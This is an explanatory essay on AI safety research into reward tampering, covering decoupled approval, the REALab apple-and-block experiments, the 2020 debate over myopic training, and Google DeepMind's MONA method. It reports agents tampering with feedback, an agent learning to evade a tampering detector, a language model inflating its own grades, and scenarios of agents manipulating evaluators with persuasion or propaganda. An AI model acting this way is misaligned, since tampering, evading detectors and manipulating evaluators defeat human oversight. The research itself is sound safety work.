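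No algorithm can learn under every possible corruption. If c replaces all feedback with the same number, for example, no information gets through. Uesato and colleagues therefore concentrate on a simple case, in which the corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent could ask about:

observed feedback = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

They call this additive query-independent corruption. The amount can depend on what the agent did, through s′, but not on what it asked.

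### Why a one-step horizon is not enough

Suppose the email assistant has a button that adds 10 to any rating it receives. The manager correctly rates doing its work 1 and pressing the button 0. In ordinary approval training, the assistant gets a rating for the action it has just taken, so k = a. It observes 1 if it works and 0 + 10 = 10 if it presses the button, so training reinforces pressing the button.

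The discount factor γ is already 0 here, so shortening the horizon can't help. Myopic training on observed approval picks the action that maximises

δ(s, a) + E[c(s′)]

and the second term rewards tampering immediately. This is the same weakness that Africa and Ting proved for agents that grade themselves. A one-step horizon does stop the assistant from spending the morning looking for the button, because the search earns nothing when it happens. The trouble comes when the button is already within reach, since one action can then both tamper and collect the inflated rating.

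### Asking about a different action

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy in each state. It carries out the first and asks the evaluator about the second, and training uses only the evaluator's answer. The two actions are sometimes the same, but only by chance.

If the assistant's policy is evenly split between working and pressing, four combinations are equally likely:

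| | Asks about working | Asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training uses only the two cases in which the action and the question match, so it compares 1 for working with 10 for pressing. Decoupled training uses all four cases. The average score is (1 + 11)/2 = 6 when the question is about working and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 when it is about pressing. The button inflates both averages by 5, so working keeps its true advantage of 1.

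Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with a slower procedure in which the agent describes an action and a person rates the description before the agent acts. An action can't corrupt a rating that already exists, which is why Christiano also wanted Hugh to rate actions beforehand. Decoupling gives similar protection on average, without making the agent wait for each rating. Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a form of Christiano's approval-direction, with a specific rule for choosing which action to ask about.

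### Why the corruption cancels

The proof for policy-gradient methods takes only a few lines. These methods adjust the policy by multiplying the observed score by g(k), the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to make action k more likely. With additive corruption, the average adjustment is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) × g(k)] + E[c(s′)] × E[g(k)]

The last term splits into a product because the corruption depends on the action taken, g depends on the action asked about, and the agent drew the two independently. E[g(k)] is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. Raising one probability lowers others, and these changes cancel when weighted by each action's probability. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves the average adjustment from uncorrupted feedback.

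In the button example, g is +½ for working and −½ for pressing, measured as a push on the log-odds of working. The average adjustments are:

| Training | Average push towards working |
|---|---|
| No corruption | ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 0 × ½ = 0.25 |
| Ordinary, with the button | ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 10 × ½ = −2.25 |
| Decoupled, with the button | ½ × 6 × ½ − ½ × 5 × ½ = 0.25 |

Uesato and colleagues analyse the direction of each update separately from where training ends up, because the final policy is hard to predict when the agent is a neural network. They prove that the policy-gradient version updates the policy in the right direction on average, but they can guarantee that it reaches the best policy only in special cases.

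The cancellation holds only on average, and individual scores can be very noisy. With an evenly split policy, the button adds either 0 or 10 to each score. This gives each score a standard deviation of 5, while the true difference between the actions is only 1. After 200 questions about each action, the standard error of the difference is still 0.5. The noise shrinks as the assistant learns to press less often, but it could slow early training, and human ratings are expensive.

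### A correction for Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also made a version for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In this version, drawing the two actions independently isn't enough.

Suppose the assistant presses the button 90% of the time in one week and 10% of the time in the next. It draws its questions from the same policy, so 90% of its questions about pressing fall in the first week, when the button adds 9 points on average. The other 10% fall in the second week, when the button adds 1 point on average. The average score for pressing is therefore 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Most questions about working fall in the second week, and their average score is 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. Pressing looks better because the changing policy has made the action and the question correlated across the two weeks,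 even though they were independent within each week.

The remedy is to weight each answer more heavily the less likely the agent was to ask the question. Both weeks then count equally for each action, and the averages return to 6 and 5. The researchers tested this in a tiny environment with one good action and one corrupting action, over 100 runs with random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent favoured the good action on at least four-fifths of its steps in 98% of runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15% of runs, and with ordinary approval training it never did.

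### Apples and movable blocks

REALab is a simulator with no separate reward channel, so feedback has to pass through objects in the same 3D world as the agent. A pair of blocks stores a number as the distance between them. The feedback system sets the number by moving one block, and the agent then reads the distance. But the agent can also tamper with the feedback by pushing, carrying or throwing the blocks. Disturbing one block distorts only the next reading, while disturbing the other distorts every later reading.

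The main task was to collect apples in a large room. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 sat behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampered with if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

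To produce approval ratings, the researchers first trained an agent on the true reward, delivered through a channel it couldn't tamper with. They then used the agent's estimate of each action's value, minus the average over all actions, as the rating. This artificial evaluator neither rewarded nor penalised tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average apple score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, long horizon | 78% | 1.0 |
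| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of moving them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. The agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off.

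Agents whose approval was not decoupled behaved as the theory predicts. They gathered apples until their route happened to bring them next to a block, and then they picked it up or threw it. One threw a block and then finished the task, so agents that tamper don't always stop doing their work. Africa and Ting saw something similar in a language model, Mistral-7B, which inflated its own grades in arithmetic while still getting about 75% of the answers right.

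Tampering fell most, from 78% to 26% or 18%, when approval replaced ordinary rewards. The short horizon may not account for all of the fall, because the approval agents also had an expert's opinion of every move, which the ordinary agent lacked. Decoupling then removed roughly half to two-thirds of the remaining tampering. Its effect on the apple score is less certain, because the two policy-gradient agents differ by only 0.3, and each figure is an average over two training runs whose scores could differ by nearly 1.

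The benefit of a short horizon also depends on the task. Uesato and colleagues expect real approval-trained agents to choose among large actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller. A single instruction might set off a long sequence of tampering, in which case a one-step horizon would give little protection. They reran the comparison on a second apple task, this time with an evaluator trained to avoid tampering. Ordinary rewards led to tampering in 68% of episodes, while every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3%, whether or not its feedback was decoupled. When the evaluator was indifferent to tampering, its own policy often disturbed the blocks on this task, and so did the agents trained on its ratings.

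Penalising detected tampering, a more obvious solution, can teach an agent to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, subtracted a penalty when it detected any, and ended the episode if it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent trained with the penalty eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. The researchers think detectors work best alongside decoupling, so that an agent gains nothing from tampering the detector misses.

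These experiments provide less evidence about whether approval-trained agents can compete with planners. The decoupled policy-gradient agent scored about 93% as much as the agent with secure access to the true reward, but its ratings came from that second agent, a long-horizon learner that had to solve the task first. The result shows that an agent can learn from a well-informed evaluator through a channel it could corrupt, but not that it could match a planner on a task nobody has solved yet.

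### When the evaluator has been persuaded

The proof assumes that corruption shifts every rating equally, though equal shifts aren't strictly necessary. If the button set every score to 10 instead of adding 10, the averages in the evenly split case would be 5.5 for working and 5 for pressing, so working would still rank higher. The main danger is corruption that favours particular actions.

Replace the button with persuasion. The assistant can write its manager a message arguing that messages of this kind are the most valuable thing it does. Before reading one, she rates working 1 and persuading 0. A persuaded manager still rates working 1, but she now rates persuading 10. With an evenly split policy:

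| | Asks about working | Asks about persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Persuades the manager | 1 | 10 |

The averages are now 1 for working and 5 for persuading, so decoupled training teaches the assistant to persuade. Independent draws don't help, because the manager's new opinion applies whenever the assistant asks about persuasion, whatever action it has just taken. In the proof, the corruption now depends on k, so the last term no longer splits or cancels.

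Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and accept that they will often be available in real settings. They suspect that decoupling could still work if the agent rarely takes them. If the assistant persuades with probability p and the effect lasts for one step, the average rating of persuasion is 10p, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 0.1. An assistant that starts at 5% would therefore learn to persuade less, while one that starts at 20% would learn to persuade more. Christiano's Arthur had a similar threshold, beyond which its expectation of hacking Hugh became self-fulfilling.

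Lasting effects remove this protection. After one successful message, the manager may stay persuaded for months and rate persuasion 10 every time, even if the assistant never sends another message. If the message had instead shifted every score by 10, even a lasting shift would have done no harm, because the order of the actions would be unchanged.

REALab can't test this case. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its blocks can shift all later feedback by a constant or change the feedback at the current step, but can't permanently raise the ratings of specific actions. The assumption of equal shifts doesn't hold exactly in REALab either, so the experiments do show that the method tolerates some violations. But they don't show how it would cope with an evaluator who changes her mind. The apple tasks also didn't require the agent to handle the blocks, and the team had to place them near the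 apples so that agents would discover tampering. By contrast, an assistant that writes to its manager all day would come across persuasion in its ordinary work.

For a chatbot, it is doubtful that the action can even be separated from the question. To ask someone to rate a reply, the system has to show it to her, and a manipulative reply can influence her rating as she reads. Decoupling would protect against the influence of replies she has already received in conversation, if they changed all her ratings equally, but not against the influence of the reply she is rating.

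### Harm without an incentive

Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering, but an agent can still try it. Shah points out that the experiments reset the world after every episode, so no damage lasted. An agent that deletes the code for its reward function while exploring has already done the harm, even if training never reinforces the deletion. He thinks the method suits cases where each act of tampering does a little damage and only many such acts would be serious. A more advanced agent that reasons before acting might never try tampering if it had no incentive to.

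In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimisation as ways of removing an agent's incentive to control some delicate part of the world, such as a person's preferences. An agent without that incentive can still change those preferences as a side effect. In general, the approach is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They think people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, but proving that any system is stable remains an open problem.

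Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its own grades even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether people deploy it or what data they use for later training.

### An evaluator who has to know

The other main assumption is that δ is right. Shah considers this a fairly weak assumption as far as tampering goes, because the evaluator doesn't have to recognise or penalise tampering. If an assistant proposes to overwrite the file of satisfaction scores, the user only has to see that this does nothing to help her. But she may not see that if the assistant describes the overwrite as "cleaning up old records". She might then rate the proposal highly, and decoupling would not correct her mistake.

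The assumption is much stronger for the task itself. The evaluator often has to rate an action the agent didn't take, so she must predict what would happen instead of watching it. Uesato and colleagues expect this to make good feedback harder to give. They add that the ratings should ideally account for what the agent will actually do next. Their artificial evaluator rated each action as if the agent would play perfectly afterwards, so it could approve the first step of a plan the agent couldn't yet finish. A human evaluator would have to revise her ratings as the agent improved.

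*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes the decoupling algorithms as a particularly pure form of feedback on the process, because they prevent the rating from depending directly on the outcome. This also limits the agent's capability, because it can't learn directly from outcomes. Suppose the email assistant sends a message and the client renews. The assistant is trained on the manager's opinion of a different message, which was sampled at the same moment and may never have been sent. The renewal can improve the assistant only by changing the manager's later ratings.

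## The 2020 dispute over whether short-sighted training helps

Under short-sighted training, a client's later renewal can't be used to reward the email assistant directly, so the manager has to foresee it when judging the assistant's work. In a 2020 essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this is a serious disadvantage and that the training adds little safety. Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Abram Demski replied online, as did Evan Hubinger, who studies how trained networks might develop goals of their own. They presented no new experiments, but they set out the disagreement more clearly than anyone had before.

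Ngo defined myopic training as training with γ = 0 on an approval function M(s, a), which scores action a in state s before anyone sees its consequences. He counted an agent's thoughts during a step as part of its action, so an evaluator could rate them too.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo first argues that a one-step horizon makes no difference in principle. If the evaluator's ratings are the action values q\* of some reward, the same actions are best for a myopic agent and a far-sighted one. Planning helps both, because it is a good way to work out which action has the highest value.

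The conversion also works in the other direction. For any approval function M, this reward gives a far-sighted agent the same best policy, where s′ is the state that the action leads to:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

The formula rearranges the definition of q\* and replaces q\* with M. A far-sighted agent will collect the value of the next state anyway, so the reward deducts that value in advance.

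Suppose the email assistant can be in three states: a contract is running out, the client has asked a question, or the client is annoyed. With invented approval ratings and γ = 0.9, the conversion gives:

| State | Action | Leads to | Approval M | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract running out | Friendly note | Question | 8 | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 |
| Contract running out | Blunt reminder | Annoyed | 3 | 3 − 0.9 × 6 = −2.4 |
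| Question | Answer it | End | 10 | 10 |
| Question | Ignore it | Annoyed | 2 | 2 − 0.9 × 6 = −3.4 |
| Annoyed | Apologise | Question | 6 | 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3 |
| Annoyed | Another reminder | End | 1 | 1 |

The myopic agent looks at the approval column and sends the friendly note, answers questions and apologises to annoyed clients. The far-sighted agent adds up rewards, so it values the note followed by an answer at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the blunt reminder followed by an apology and an answer at −2.4 − 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 3. These totals equal the original approval ratings, so it makes the same choices as the myopic agent.

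The deduction is essential because a far-sighted agent that just added up the approval ratings could ignore the client, apologise, and ignore the client again. Repeating this forever would be worth about 38.9, compared with 10 for answering the question. This is Knox and Stone's positive circuits problem. Under the converted reward, each round trip loses the agent 6.1, so it answers the question.

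### The same best policy, but different mistakes

The conversion proves that a short horizon doesn't make a perfect agent safe if the best policy for its approval function is dangerous. A far-sighted agent could in principle have learned the same policy.

Turner thought people could easily read too much into this. Suppose M gives every action in every state a random score between 0 and 1. An agent that follows those scores behaves randomly, yet the formula still produces a reward for which its behaviour is optimal. If being optimal for some reward made an agent likely to seek power, this random agent would be likely to seek power too. Turner argued that most policies don't seek power even though every policy is optimal for some reward, so an argument about approval has to use facts about how people actually approve of things.

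The two signals also differ in how easily an agent can learn from them. In the table, the friendly note earns −1 at first, and the far-sighted agent has to discover that a 10 will follow. The myopic agent gets its 8 immediately. Shah said that converting approval into reward throws away the evaluator's work in deciding which action deserves the credit. With a fixed approval signal, a developer could even use ordinary supervised learning, which trains a network to reproduce given answers. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better after this trivial conversion. His case for far-sighted training was that an evaluator could also correct her earlier ratings once she saw the results.

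Shah's main defence was that small errors in a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. A simple calculation supports part of this argument. If every number the evaluator gives may be wrong by up to ε, a myopic agent never takes an action whose correct rating is more than 2ε below the best available. A far-sighted agent with discount factor γ adds up the errors in many rewards, so it may take an action whose correct value is as much as 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, those limits are 0.2 and 20.

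The myopic agent's small mistakes can still add up, and over a long period it could lose as much in total. But a small error won't make any single action disastrous, as long as the error is small for every action. Ngo disputed that condition, saying that one small mistake in how the evaluator forms her ratings can distort a great many of them at once.

### Berries and boats

Ngo's example was an agent that collects berries. If a far-sighted agent earns points for each berry, it has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since these help with almost any goal. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental subgoals. A short-sighted agent could instead be trained with an evaluator who approves of each action to the extent that she expects it to lead to more berries. If she predicts correctly, she will approve of the same power-seeking actions.

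Shah replied that a real person who sees the agent trying to take over the world to get berries will disapprove. Ngo answered that a person giving rewards could also deduct points for this, if she was just as able to notice it. Shah accepted this but believed people are much better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

Shah also mentioned OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which steered in circles. A person rating its actions wouldn't have approved, but Shah conceded that a person handing out rewards would probably have stopped it too. The example therefore shows the advantage of a person over an automatic score, and gives little evidence about whether short-sighted training helps.

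Earlier experiments give each side some support. Shah cited the COACH research on how people judge an agent's choices, and Knox and Stone's results with circling cars also support his view. But in the 2017 experiments, far-sighted agents learned well from people's judgements of short clips.

Ngo thought the COACH tasks were too easy to settle the question, because the trainers already knew what they wanted the agent to do. For an agent that has to find new strategies, he expected a person to rate an action by predicting where it leads and judging that outcome. Shah doubted that people usually think this way. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they do so by comparing predicted outcomes.

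Turner imagined an agent that maximises how much fun he has in a day, and another that maximises his approval of each action, based on whether he thinks it will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first to take over the world, and thought he wouldn't have much fun that day if it did. He argued that the second would take over only if many of his roughly independent judgements all favoured steps of the same dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the judgements aren't independent, because Turner would base all of them on the same expectations about what leads to fun.

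If Turner has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each step of a ten-step plan, the chance that he approves all ten is one in ten billion when his errors are independent, but 10% when a single mistaken belief causes them all. Real ratings fall somewhere between these two cases, and neither Turner nor Ngo had evidence about where.

### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Ngo treated tampering with software separately from manipulating people. He accepted that a far-sighted agent would seek out situations in which it could inflate its feedback, while a myopic agent would at most exploit the ones it reached. But he thought agents were unlikely to stumble on ways to alter their training code if developers took basic precautions. An agent that did alter it would probably have meant to, and he wanted developers to prevent that intention from forming. The REALab team had to place the blocks near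 the apples, which fits his view that such discoveries are rare.

Ngo found the argument for myopia somewhat persuasive when applied to manipulation of the evaluator, who is much easier for an agent to reach than the training code. But he leaned towards thinking that manipulation would be just as much of a problem with myopic agents if they were good enough to compete with far-sighted ones. He argued that to train such an agent, the evaluator has to predict accurately how its actions will serve long-term goals, and that making these predictions can expose her to manipulation.

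Suppose a myopic agent writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, and each paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a whole novel containing pro-AI propaganda, then writes the first paragraph. To judge this paragraph, the evaluator works out how the book will continue. In doing so she reads the propaganda, which influences her to rate the paragraph slightly higher. Training then reinforces the planning that produced the paragraph.

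The evaluator might try to predict that the book will contain propaganda without working out what it says, but the propaganda could be part of what makes the book sell, so she has to examine it to judge the paragraph properly. Ngo also considered whether a prediction could be detailed enough to judge the work but too rough to manipulate her. He thought this unlikely, because engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does. An evaluator who approves of making particular nuts and bolts for a rocket, months before anyone fits them, needs a prediction so detailed that it would probably also reproduce a persuasive argument.

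This is Ngo's strongest argument, but it assumes that the agent already plans to manipulate. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers who developed MONA, about the novel example. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training, but thought an agent was much less likely to learn it. Training changes a policy gradually, and the first steps of a manipulative plan will usually look odd to the evaluator. She can discourage the plan without detecting it, by rating those steps a little lower than sensible ones.

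Filan offered a counterexample in which each small change is rewarded. An AI makes chemicals, and by chance one of them leaves people slightly woozy and happy. The evaluator imagines trying it, predicts that she would then give it a thumbs up, and so gives it one now. The AI then has an immediate incentive to make the next chemical a little stronger. Lindner's only answer was that an evaluator who rates chemicals this way is letting the outcome reward influence her approval.

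The two of them concluded that approval fails when an evaluator foresees that an action will pay off but not the bad way the payoff will come about. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to reward the action, and one who foresees both the payoff and how it comes about will disapprove. Lindner thought it was unusual for a person who imagines events step by step to predict the result without the cause. He agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, because some bettors might foresee a payoff whose cause the evaluator doesn't know.

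Filan suggested another case, in which an agent sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The evaluator can see that the company or program will reach the target, but not what it will do on the way. Lindner said that approving such a step amounts to approving the outcome in advance, and that he and his colleagues had no general method for designing approval that avoids this.

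Lindner also pointed out that predicting an influence is different from undergoing it. Someone who learns from a simulation that she will take a drug and then approve of everything has reason to be suspicious, but once she has taken it, she may not be. This distinction helps more in Filan's chemical example than in Ngo's, because reading a predicted argument in full is much like reading the argument itself.

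### Waiting for the client's reply

Ngo's other main objection was about capability. Suppose an agent sends an email. In myopic training, the evaluator has to judge the email right away. In far-sighted training, she can give it 0 and reward the agent later, when a reply shows how well the email worked. The learning algorithm then credits some of that reward to the decision to send the email, so she never has to know why it worked.

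According to Ngo, a myopic agent's evaluator has to understand in advance every method she wants the agent to learn. He thought building the Go program AlphaGo this way would have taken years or decades longer, because its trainers would have had to understand the advantages of each move, whereas a simple program can tell who won a game.

Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to rate an action. If people can't trust the agent to choose what they would consider good, they have to make the prediction themselves, perhaps with the agent's help. Ngo accepted this for plans that take years or decades. But he expected most training to happen in simulations, where developers can easily see how things turn out, and he thought many real consequences would show up within minutes. After releasing an agent, developers could still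 reward it for what it did a week or a month earlier. He said he would think better of myopic training if algorithms turned out to be bad at crediting actions for results that come much later.

Shah also proposed a compromise in which the evaluator watches a whole episode before rating each action separately. Ngo called this semi-myopia. The discount factor is still 0, so each action is reinforced only according to its own rating, but the evaluator knows the results when giving that rating.

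Applied to a message that the email assistant sends on Monday, the three kinds of training compare as follows:

| Training | When the manager rates Monday's message | What can raise the score that trains it |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | On Monday | How good the message looks on Monday |
| Semi-myopic | At the end of the month | How things turned out, and whatever has changed her mind by then |
| Far-sighted | On Monday, but later ratings count too | Every later rating that the message helps to raise |

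Semi-myopia lets the assistant learn much of what it would otherwise miss. If a Thursday email wins a renewal, the manager can rate it highly at the end of the month, even if she didn't know on Thursday that it would work.

However, it also brings back multi-step manipulation. Suppose Monday's message persuades the manager to grade the assistant by the number of replies it gets. At the end of the month, she gives high ratings to the emails that drew the most replies, and to the message that changed her mind. Ngo pointed out that she is now crediting earlier actions for later results herself, just as a far-sighted algorithm would have done. The manipulation works much the same whether a person or an algorithm does this. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation that takes a certain number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before rating them.

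Ngo and Shah had partly been talking about different things. Shah assumed that the evaluator had the same information under both kinds of training, and noted that most algorithms don't use any rewards until an episode ends, so the evaluator could wait until then to give them. Ngo had not distinguished between rating an action after seeing its results and letting later rewards reinforce it. He edited his essay to separate the two, and concluded that semi-myopia reduces the loss of capability but is more open to manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with outcome-based approval later supported the claim about manipulation.

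A developer can also shorten the wait before the evaluator rates an action. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah later suggested letting the evaluator see the immediate result of each action before rating it. The evaluator could then tell, for example, that a click had opened the wrong page. This avoids many silly errors and leaves the agent very little time to influence the evaluator.

### Imitating the evaluator

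Ngo's argument about manipulation assumes that the evaluator of a competitive myopic agent must predict what the agent's actions will lead to. Hubinger challenged this premise, since an agent that learns by imitation doesn't receive such predictions. In the version Hubinger had in mind, which is part of the iterated amplification research programme, a person answers a question with the help of many AI assistants. Training then adjusts the agent to match her answer as closely as possible, using an automatic measure of the difference between the two answers instead of an evaluator's rating.

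Suppose the manager and her assistants write an email to the client, and the agent has to imitate it without seeing it. If the agent adds a clever message to the manager, its version becomes less like theirs and it does worse. The manager never judges the agent's email. She may have thought carefully about the long-term effects of her own, though, and the agent benefits from that foresight by imitating what she wrote.

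This argument depends on nobody looking at the agent's answer to judge how good it is. If a person reads and rates the answer, the agent can gain by influencing them, and the method becomes training on approval. Hubinger thought Ngo's way of converting imitation into far-sighted training made this change.

An agent's time horizon matters for imitation too. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger considers an imitator with a discount rate of zero, which will never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. If the manager's later emails depended on the agent's earlier ones, for example, a far-sighted imitator might steer the correspondence towards simple subjects on which her emails are easy to copy. *Open Problems in Myopia* also warns that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe, even if the person being imitated would only take safe actions.

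Ngo called the counterexample reasonable and added a note about it to his essay, but he didn't change his conclusion, because he didn't expect this kind of imitation to be capable enough to compete with other methods. An imitator can't do better than the person and her assistants except by accident, while approval lets her reward a good idea she would never have had herself. Whether imitation is competitive therefore depends on how much the assistants add to what she could do alone.

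### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Ngo, Shah and Hubinger agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. If ratings reflect long-term effects, an agent can earn high ratings by reasoning about those effects. The training horizon limits which rewards are used to adjust an action, but it does not limit how far ahead the trained network looks.

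Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had asked the broader question of when a trained network will itself search for ways to achieve some objective, and how that objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on. The email assistant might learn to care about what the manager thinks of each email. It might instead learn to care about renewals, if predicting them is a good way to get high ratings. Both versions could earn the same ratings in training and behave differently afterwards.

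Carlsmith, a philosopher who has studied whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, makes a similar point about the length of training episodes. He thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even when the episodes are short. Training a model on approval that takes account of distant consequences seems to be training of this kind.

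Hubinger cared more about myopic thinking than about myopic training. He hoped that an agent that thinks myopically would have no reason to behave well in training and then do something else later. He thought far-sighted training could plausibly produce such an agent. Ngo went further and expected that far-sighted training could produce any desirable way of thinking at least as easily as myopic training could. Neither could say exactly what myopic thinking was, and Ngo listed this as a gap in the research.

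The ambiguity caused some of the disagreement. Turner realised that he had been discussing agents that think myopically while Ngo had been discussing agents trained myopically. Demski concluded that a discount factor of 0 is not very informative by itself, since a far-sighted reasoner can supply the ratings. He suggested that a useful definition of myopic training should support Shah's claim that small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. Feedback would meet this standard if its errors on separate questions were independent, but not if one mistaken conclusion about human values influenced a series of later judgements. Demski didn't know how to make this definition precise.

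### Whether the evaluator stays ahead

Shah thought the main disagreement was about whether a person can give approval on any basis other than an estimate of how good the consequences will be. He agreed that an evaluator will probably have to rely on consequences if the agent is cleverer than she is. She may not understand its reasons for an action, so she can judge mostly by results. In that case, he expected myopic training to have little or no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, because developers would be counting on good behaviour in training to carry over to situations the evaluator can't assess.

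But Shah thought the evaluator could plausibly remain more capable than the agent. The evaluator might be a person with many AI assistants, who would work more slowly and use more resources than the agent. The agent could then become much more capable than any unaided person without surpassing the evaluator. It could still find strategies she hadn't thought of, as long as she would have found them with enough time. She could recognise bad methods as well as good results, so her approval would contain information that a count of berries lacks.

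Ngo broadly accepted this description of the disagreement, but he had assumed throughout that the evaluator was more intelligent than the agent. In his view, a more intelligent evaluator still has to predict outcomes, and those predictions expose her to manipulation. He thought the answer would depend on what happens when a person and her AI assistants evaluate something together, which nobody knew in 2020. In the meantime, he favoured adding some myopic supervision to a mostly far-sighted process.

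How far ahead the evaluator has to be depends on the task. Ngo thought his objections were weaker for agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. In the interview with Filan, Lindner said he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have come up with it himself. A myopic agent trained on his approval might therefore become a better researcher than he is.

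## MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Rohin Shah, who defended short-sighted training against Ngo in 2020, later helped turn it into a testable method. He was the senior author of the Google DeepMind paper that introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) in January 2025. Farquhar and colleagues added several results in an April revision and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

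Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the problem, which doesn't work if nobody notices. MONA is meant for plans that the evaluator can't recognise as bad. It removes the reward for long-term plans she doesn't understand, including excellent ones.

The method gives each action two scores. The immediate reward I(s, a) comes from the task itself. The approval A(s, a) is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The two kinds of training then compare as follows:

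Ordinary: choose a to maximise I(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards

MONA: choose a to maximise I(s, a) + A(s, a)

Suppose the email assistant earns 1 point for a same-day reply. A blunt reminder earns that point and the manager gives it an approval score of 2, for a total of 3. A friendly note earns no immediate reward but gets an approval score of 8. MONA reinforces the note because its total is higher, and nothing the client does next month changes either total.

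MONA requires few changes to standard reinforcement learning. After the agent finishes an episode, the training program splits the record into single steps, adds each step's approval to its reward, and runs a standard update as if every step were a whole episode.

### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

Developers can also choose a longer horizon of M steps. Training then counts the immediate rewards of M steps and the evaluator's approval at the end of them:

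choose a to maximise E[I₁ + γI₂ + … (M terms) + A]

Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and setting M to the length of the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. A discount factor only shrinks later rewards, whereas M excludes all rewards past the cut-off. With γ = 0.9 and no cut-off, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, but with M = 5 it adds nothing to the sum.

A distant reward can still affect behaviour indirectly if M is greater than 1. With M = 2, Monday's email gets credit for Tuesday's reward, and Tuesday's email gets credit for Wednesday's. Training therefore adapts Monday's behaviour to what the assistant will do on Tuesday, which is itself shaped by Wednesday's reward. Farquhar and colleagues say these effects are hard to predict, but expect them to be milder than those of optimising for Wednesday's reward directly.

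How capable the agent becomes depends on the approval. A perfect evaluator would again produce a perfect agent. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the value an imperfect expert would get by taking over from the next state, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. For example, the manager would send a friendly note herself and earn 6 in total, but she can tell that the total would be 7 if she took over after a discount offer had been sent. A MONA agent would therefore send the offer, whereas an agent trained to imitate her would send the note.

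The proof assumes that the approval is exact. It also measures success by the reward the designer wrote down, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that reward counts as successful.

### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to work out an agent's incentives. Each decision, state and reward is a point in the diagram, with arrows to the points it affects. They apply a rule, which Everitt, Carey and others proved in 2021, that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective.

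In ordinary training, one such chain starts from Monday's email:

Monday's email → Monday's situation → Tuesday's situation → Tuesday's rating

Similar chains lead to every later rating, and all of those ratings count. The assistant therefore has an incentive to control every later situation and every later rating. Under MONA, Tuesday's rating doesn't count towards Monday's decision, and no arrow leads from it to anything that does. Only two chains are left:

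Monday's email → Monday's situation → Monday's immediate reward

Monday's email → Monday's situation → Monday's approval

This gives the theorem that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but not any later state or reward. The assistant gains nothing on Monday by making the manager more generous on Tuesday, but it still gains by making her believe that Monday's email will turn out well, whether or not it will.

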